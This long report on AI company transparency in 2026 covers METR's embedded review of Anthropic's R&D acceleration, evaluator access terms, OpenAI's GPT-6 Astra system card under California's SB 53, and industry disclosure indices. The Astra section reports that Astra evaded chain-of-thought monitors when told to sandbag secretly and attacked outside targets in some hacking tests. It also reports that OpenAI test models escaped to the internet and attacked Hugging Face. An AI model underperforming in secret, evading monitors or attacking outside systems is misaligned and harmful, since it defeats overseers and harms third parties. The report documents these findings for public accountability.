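METR agreed with Anthropic's main point that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The two views are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high. METR had also agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but had criticised the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had wrongly counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

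Anthropic's public position on the threshold changed quickly that autumn. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a filing called an S-1. In early November, Cotra reports, it told investors in the S-1 that it “may imminently meet” the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, five days after METR's review, it said it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and the acceleration it expected from future models, not on an acceleration it had already observed from current ones. Some of the change since August could still reflect real progress, because Anthropic had newer models by then.

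### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's review was a by-product of a larger project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the practical details. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time employees at the company. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

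METR called the access unprecedented, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

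Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. For the public part of its case, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

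| Basis for the estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR said that most of the other assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also rather slow, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

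In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and then returned to its old rate. Adding the newer internal models to the graph makes a lasting change in the rate look more likely, but outsiders could not have drawn that graph themselves.

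METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

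### The evidence readers didn't get

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

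Anthropic told METR that the redactions were “aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers”. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, publicly acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a stronger argument than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-4's parameter count. If the danger is that AI progress is becoming too fast to control, publishing what sped it up could make the danger worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, so the redactions were consistent with the company's stated policy. They also protected its lead over rivals shortly before it sold shares. As with GPT-4, outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

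Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress might be able to examine the evidence without revealing it to other laboratories, which would address much of McCandlish's objection.

In September, Cotra (2026) had made the general case against this kind of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. An auditor can certify a company's accounts without publishing every invoice because accountants agree on how to read them. Researchers have no such settled methods for studying loss of control of AI, so two competent evaluators could see the same private evidence and disagree. METR's experience supports her. METR wrote that much of the redacted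 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine them.

Readers can still see the trend in the index and METR's alternative estimates. With a low estimate of 1.1, they can see that the public data don't rule out a much smaller speed-up. Outsiders can also test newer models as Anthropic releases them to see whether the trend continues, and compare the August wording with METR's account of the private version. But they can't check why METR settled on about 2 within such a wide range, or why it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement “much more than would be ideal”.

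That makes METR's independence important, but METR pointed out that a company may give it less access next time if it criticises the company's redactions.

### Who controls an outside review

Evaluators had seen private versions of Anthropic's reports before. Anthropic shared drafts with and without the redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it said the private evidence it had received included five passages missing from the public version. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could still assure readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR said otherwise.

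The terms of these reviews changed in the autumn of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. The three METR researchers published it on 20 October and said that Anthropic had made no redactions and that their conclusions had not changed while Anthropic reviewed it. But they had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so Anthropic had much less to redact than in November. A review without redactions can therefore rest on less evidence than one with many.

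By then, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, had promised METR “employee-like access” and said that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it wanted evaluators to examine that information and share their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but kept the right to require certain redactions.

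OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research explained its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce explained its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What the company can do | What the evaluator can tell readers |
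|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic, older terms | Veto the review or redact any part of it | They reported that there were no redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
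| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redaction of non-public information, and bar results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete findings whether or not Transluce appeals, so at least one body besides the company's managers will know what the public version omits.

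The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter most. METR's finding at Anthropic depended partly on the scores of unreleased models, which an evaluator working under Transluce's terms could not have published. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These rights to describe what is missing let readers know that something was left out, though they still don't learn what it was.

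OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot with Transluce much more restrictive than the “employee level” access he had described. Transluce agreed that its access was not comparable. It will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

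All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, had the power to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should at least request one next time.

### What “twice as fast” became

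AP (2026) summarised METR's finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems “around twice as quickly as it was a year ago”. That is close to METR's main estimate, but it omits the range and the limit to well-specified tasks. Readers could also take it to mean that Anthropic was releasing models twice as often, which METR did not claim. Further into the article, AP did convey that the number was uncertain by quoting a post by Anthropic's McCandlish, who wrote that “AI is speeding up our research, but it’s hard to say exactly how much”.

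The specialists gave far more detail and drew bolder conclusions. Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already, and called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That condition is essential because METR had measured an acceleration up to October and published no forecast for later models. Cotra said she had not seen the unredacted report.

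Mowshowitz reported METR's wide uncertainty, but called the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. That range was the METR team's judgement of what would not surprise it. METR had calculated an interval only for the index, from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz also listed among METR's central conclusions that it had observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. He pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so his readers could not learn which ones METR had considered.

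## GPT-6 Astra: risk ratings promised in a framework and missing from the system card

Anthropic itself wrote the thresholds in its safety framework, but since 1 January 2026 a California law has required the largest AI companies to publish such frameworks and follow them. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the AI industry, accused OpenAI of breaking that law. OpenAI had published a framework in May that sorts dangers into tiers. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

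### A law that enforces companies' own rules

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
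- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators (a system card can serve as this report)
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or about how well they follow the framework.

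Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fortune (2026) lists the scenarios the law covers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks that an AI carries out by itself, and AI that evades human control. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

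California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. Still, the promises that critics accused Google of breaking in 2025 carried no legal penalty.

SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address but leaves most of the content to the company. “It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are,” said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). He added that once a company has set the rules, it has to follow them.

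### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI has long used its Preparedness Framework to rate dangerous abilities as High or Critical. On 28 May 2026 it added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework covers four risks and defines tiers for three of them.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
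|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Adds little to public sources, or helps with known methods of attack | Lets a small organisation attack on a large scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
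| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Loss of control | Does complex tasks less well than an expert, and deceives only in narrow tests | Roughly matches an expert, and can reliably evade several methods of detection | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

*Shortened from OpenAI's definitions. Some tiers have alternative conditions.*

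Forlini reported that OpenAI had said it would assign every new model a tier in all four categories, but the framework is less definite. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with the tiers “where appropriate and practicable”, that it was still developing a way to assess manipulation, and that most of its loss-of-control tiers were “exploratory”. It also said it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and publishes “details of these assessments” in system cards or other reports at launch. OpenAI never explicitly promised to publish the tier, but a reader told that a company sorts models into tiers and publishes details of the result would expect to learn it.

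### Checking the system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, gives ratings only under the older Preparedness Framework. It also restates the ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol, a previous-generation model. The two frameworks' definitions overlap enough that readers can work out some of the missing tiers.

| Risk in the new framework | Rating of GPT-5.6 Sol | Rating of GPT-6 Astra | Astra's likely tier |
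|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High | Critical | 3 |
| CBRN weapons | High (biological and chemical) | High (biological and chemical) | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | No tiers exist |
| Loss of control | None, but below High for AI self-improvement | None, but below High for AI self-improvement | Unclear |

*The ratings are OpenAI's. The last column compares the wording of the two frameworks.*

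For cyber offence, the definitions of Critical and Tier 3 are almost identical, so readers got the same information even though OpenAI left out the label. They also got a good deal of evidence. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without any hints from the company's experts. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and built a working attack. The test version turned out to lack some of the browser's defences, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. In another test, Astra took at most 12 hours to find a way to gain extra privileges in a well-defended operating system.

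For biological and chemical weapons, the High rating closely matches Tier 2, since both concern help for novices with known threats. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical. OpenAI also gave human scores. Astra answered 55.8% of a set of virology questions correctly, while experts averaged 22.1%. xAI left that expert average out of its card for Grok 4.5. OpenAI's card has no tests for radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI explained in the framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

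Harmful manipulation is the weakest part of the Californian complaint. OpenAI had not defined any risk tiers for manipulation, so it could not have published one, and SB 53 doesn't include manipulation among its catastrophic risks. The framework covers it because the same document has to satisfy the European code. The card also has no section on influence operations or election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release often addresses these dangers better than testing beforehand.

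Readers can't infer the tier for the remaining category, loss of control. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The framework's nearest equivalent is AI self-improvement, which the newer framework treats as only one of several ways people might lose control of a model.

The card omits the ratings even though it has long sections of evidence on whether Astra stays within its limits and whether people can tell when it doesn't. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a monitor reading only this reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one set of questions, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

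Other results were more reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, monitors that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide the long calculations it needed for difficult mathematics. In a simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, it received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting that appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets such as open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute couldn't tell how much suspecting that the setting was fake influenced Astra's behavior.

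These results could support more than one tier. Astra's rating for self-improvement suggests that it falls short of an expert researcher, which points to Tier 1. But its skill at hiding from monitors that read its reasoning is one of the abilities in Tier 2. Deciding whether it can evade detection "reliably" and by enough methods takes judgement, and OpenAI had the most information to decide. Because the system card omits the tier, readers can't see what the company concluded.

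### “Confident” of compliance

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, a phrase from its May announcement of the newer framework (OpenAI, 2026).

This explains why the cards use the older ratings, but it doesn't answer the accusation. OpenAI wrote in the newer document that “this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework” for the purposes of SB 53, so that is the document the law requires it to follow. OpenAI could respond better by pointing to the words “where appropriate and practicable”, or by arguing that the pages on alignment and monitoring already summarise its assessment of loss of control. Forlini reported neither argument and wrote that it was unclear why OpenAI had published no tiers.

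OpenAI may have assigned tiers and kept them in an internal report. That would satisfy its commitment to use them, but SB 53 also requires a public summary of the results. A court would have to decide whether a summary without the tiers meets that requirement.

The omission was awkward because OpenAI had just lost control of some of its models. In July, models it was testing reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune reported that OpenAI wanted the rules to require more than reporting. Three weeks later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of falling short on the reporting the law already required.

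### What has happened since

OpenAI could have answered much of the complaint by adding one line per tier to the card. After the accusation, it revised the card on 22 and 29 September to correct some health scores and to cover two smaller models and a new kind of agent. It again rated the smaller models under the Preparedness Framework but added no tiers.

California has acted against OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". It alleges that the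 company assured people it kept its experiments under strict control, while missing signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment.

The complaint's first page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta has announced no case over the missing tiers, but he hasn't necessarily cleared OpenAI. His office said in February that it could neither confirm nor deny investigations under SB 53.

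### “In conjunction with”

His office was commenting on an earlier accusation from the Midas Project, about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

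OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred “in conjunction with” long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex met only one of these conditions. The Midas Project had read the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model was rated High. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the wording “doesn’t look ambiguous to me”.

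Even if OpenAI's reading was right, outsiders couldn't confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project noted that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The February dispute mattered more for safety, because it was over whether OpenAI had skipped a precaution, while the September dispute was mainly over whether OpenAI had published a conclusion. But in February OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card, so others could argue with it. It has given no comparable explanation for leaving out the tiers.

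### The launch and the accusation in the press

OpenAI disclosed Astra's Critical rating 27 days before it released the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. Google had published the dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after that model's release.

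Launch coverage focused on what OpenAI had emphasised. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) put the rating in its headline and described the new restrictions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also reported the rating, but its headline is more reassuring than the system card, in which OpenAI warned that its monitoring might miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

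Android Central and the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) also repeated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI put the 100% in the opening lines of its launch post, but cautioned in the system card that the score might be artificially high because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from 2024 that it had memorized. OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's much less publicized score on that version was 31.5%.

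A journalist who relied on OpenAI's short summary of the card would not have known about the missing tiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about the launch but doesn't mention the Frontier Governance Framework. It is open about other bad news, such as Astra being harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol (its fifth point), and more open than Anthropic's earlier launch post for Fable 5. But readers could notice that the tiers were absent only if they knew that a separate document defined them.

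Fortune reported the accusation on 14 September, eleven days after the launch. Its article is right that the cards contain no tiers, but goes too far in stating that no section corresponds to any of the four risks. The Astra card has long sections on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and dozens of results that bear on loss of control. Someone who read only the article could conclude that OpenAI hid much more than it did.

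Fortune had eventually taken more care with the February dispute, changing the headline of Nolan's article to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim and moving the company's reply higher up.

### When the company writes the rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind laws like SB 53. AI changes so fast that legislatures may get detailed rules wrong, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies powers to check the companies' claims.

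The Astra case shows some benefit from this. The Midas Project could compare two public documents and did not need a leak or a source inside the company. OpenAI also had to defend itself on legal grounds, and its assurance that it complies is also subject to the ban on misleading statements.

But the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises to publish a risk tier for every model on the day of release, and another says it may publish tiers where appropriate. If neither publishes any, only the first has clearly broken its own rules. OpenAI's framework has plenty of the second kind of wording, such as a statement that the company “may solicit and obtain input from external experts”. OpenAI can also amend the framework, provided it publishes important changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, so it could end the mismatch with the system card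 by removing the tiers from the framework.

According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that the state build up its capacity for evaluation. It discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, is at OpenAI.

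Checking whether companies comply is the weaker part of the arrangement. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that legislators removed a requirement for independent safety audits from SB 53 before passing it. The public has had to depend on the attorney general, who works mostly in private, and on small groups such as the Midas Project, which can see only what a company publishes.

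Two other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could then ask OpenAI which tier it gave its latest model.

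## How much companies disclose: measurements across the industry

Most of the releases described so far drew attention because something was missing or misleading, so they can't show how common such gaps are. Several groups of researchers have checked many companies or documents against the same list of questions and tallied the results. They agree that companies disclose little about training data and compute, but they sometimes disagree on how individual companies rank.

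### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point, such as whether the company disclosed the compute for the final training run. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems after release.

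Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports on all 100 indicators. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered evidence from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Companies could respond to their draft scores, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by almost 10 points.

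The final scores averaged 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) names four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effect on society. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points on the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and 26% on compute. They earned 69% on their rules for acceptable use, which customers need and which protect the company.

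Many companies published test results that readers couldn't check. Twelve of the 13 companies reported how capable their models were, but only IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't judge whether contamination had affected the scores. Only four companies published the results of risk tests when they released their models.

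IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, were the only companies to disclose what their models cost. IBM put the total for a small model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. The rest went to data processing, experiments with training settings and post-training. At Writer, by the researchers' reading, the final run took about 80% of the budget. Because this share varies so much, nobody can work out a model's full cost from the final run alone. DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.6 million, so the whole project would have cost about $28 million at IBM's share and about $7 million at Writer's.

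Some companies explained why they withheld information. Google said that it withheld compute figures because, combined with the number of parameters and other details, they “could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach”. These figures do reveal more together than separately. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so anyone who knows two of these figures can estimate the third. Anthropic was much less specific and repeated the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators.

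### The fall since 2024

The drop from 58 to 40.7 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Nine companies were in both editions, and their published scores imply an average fall of about 5 or 6 points. Most of the rest of the drop comes from changes in which companies were scored. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged more than 60, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

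The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers revised, split or merged old ones to make the other 36. Some became stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in earlier editions with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

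According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Anthropic and the French company Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores, because companies often use these reports to disclose facts they have not published elsewhere.

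Some companies became more secretive, regardless of how disclosure is scored. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

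No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* repeats the 2025 result. The scores therefore describe models such as o3 and Claude 4, which came out before California's and the EU's disclosure laws took full effect.

### Reporting on chemical and biological tests

A company can earn the index's point for publishing risk tests without explaining them well enough for readers to interpret the results. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist they had helped to write. Its items include how many questions a test has, who or what graded the answers, which safeguards were active, and how well human experts do.

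Of 23 items, eight were fully covered in at least one report, another eight were at best partly covered, and seven were not covered in any. Coverage of any single test was much lower. OpenAI at least partly covered 11 of the 20 items that applied to a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 for a test with long written answers. Anthropic covered at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

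The companies often left out different things. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of a test about troubleshooting virology experiments. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no score for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human expert score but no confidence intervals. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had changed the protocol test from multiple choice to open answers. Reed and colleagues thought each company could improve simply by copying what its rivals already did well.

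No company gave a sample question, fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or said which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest to doing the last, because it published a threshold for each test. But one of its tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without an example readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to plan or only to recall facts.

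OpenAI reported results from a virology test that asked models to pick one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden a real increase in a dangerous ability. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the results.

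Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others. They cautioned that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison. Even so, readers of Google's chart could see that Gemini was improving, but not that it had reached the level of specialists.

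The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. Reed and colleagues covered only one kind of danger and had to use judgement in scoring, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their overall impression was that reports had become more detailed over time.

### The main companies side by side

The table combines the two studies for six leading companies, with IBM for comparison.

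| Company and model | Index score (of 100) | Compute (of 9) | Training data (of 17) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Conditions of chemical and biological tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 11 of 20 items for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0 | 3 | 7 | At most 11 of 23 items |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | 4 | 3 | At most 5 of 19 items |
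| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Not studied |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Not studied |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not studied |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | 17 | 9 | Not studied |

*The last column is from Reed and colleagues (October 2025) and counts items that a report covered at least partly. The other columns are from Wan and colleagues (December 2025), with their percentages converted into points. Training data combines their indicators on how companies acquired data and on its basic properties.*

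OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most about safety among the six, but nothing about compute that counted as disclosure. DeepSeek did nearly the reverse. Which company looks more open therefore depends on what the reader needs to know, and a single ranking can't show this. The data column is the most out of date, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have since published the data summaries that EU law requires.

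### Missing compute figures in 2026

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) provides more recent data on compute. Costa set out to forecast AI progress from public data but found too many gaps, and wrote about those instead. The audit covers 62 systems and ends on 12 August 2026. It has compute estimates for all 35 systems with downloadable weights but lacks them for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system released in 2026.

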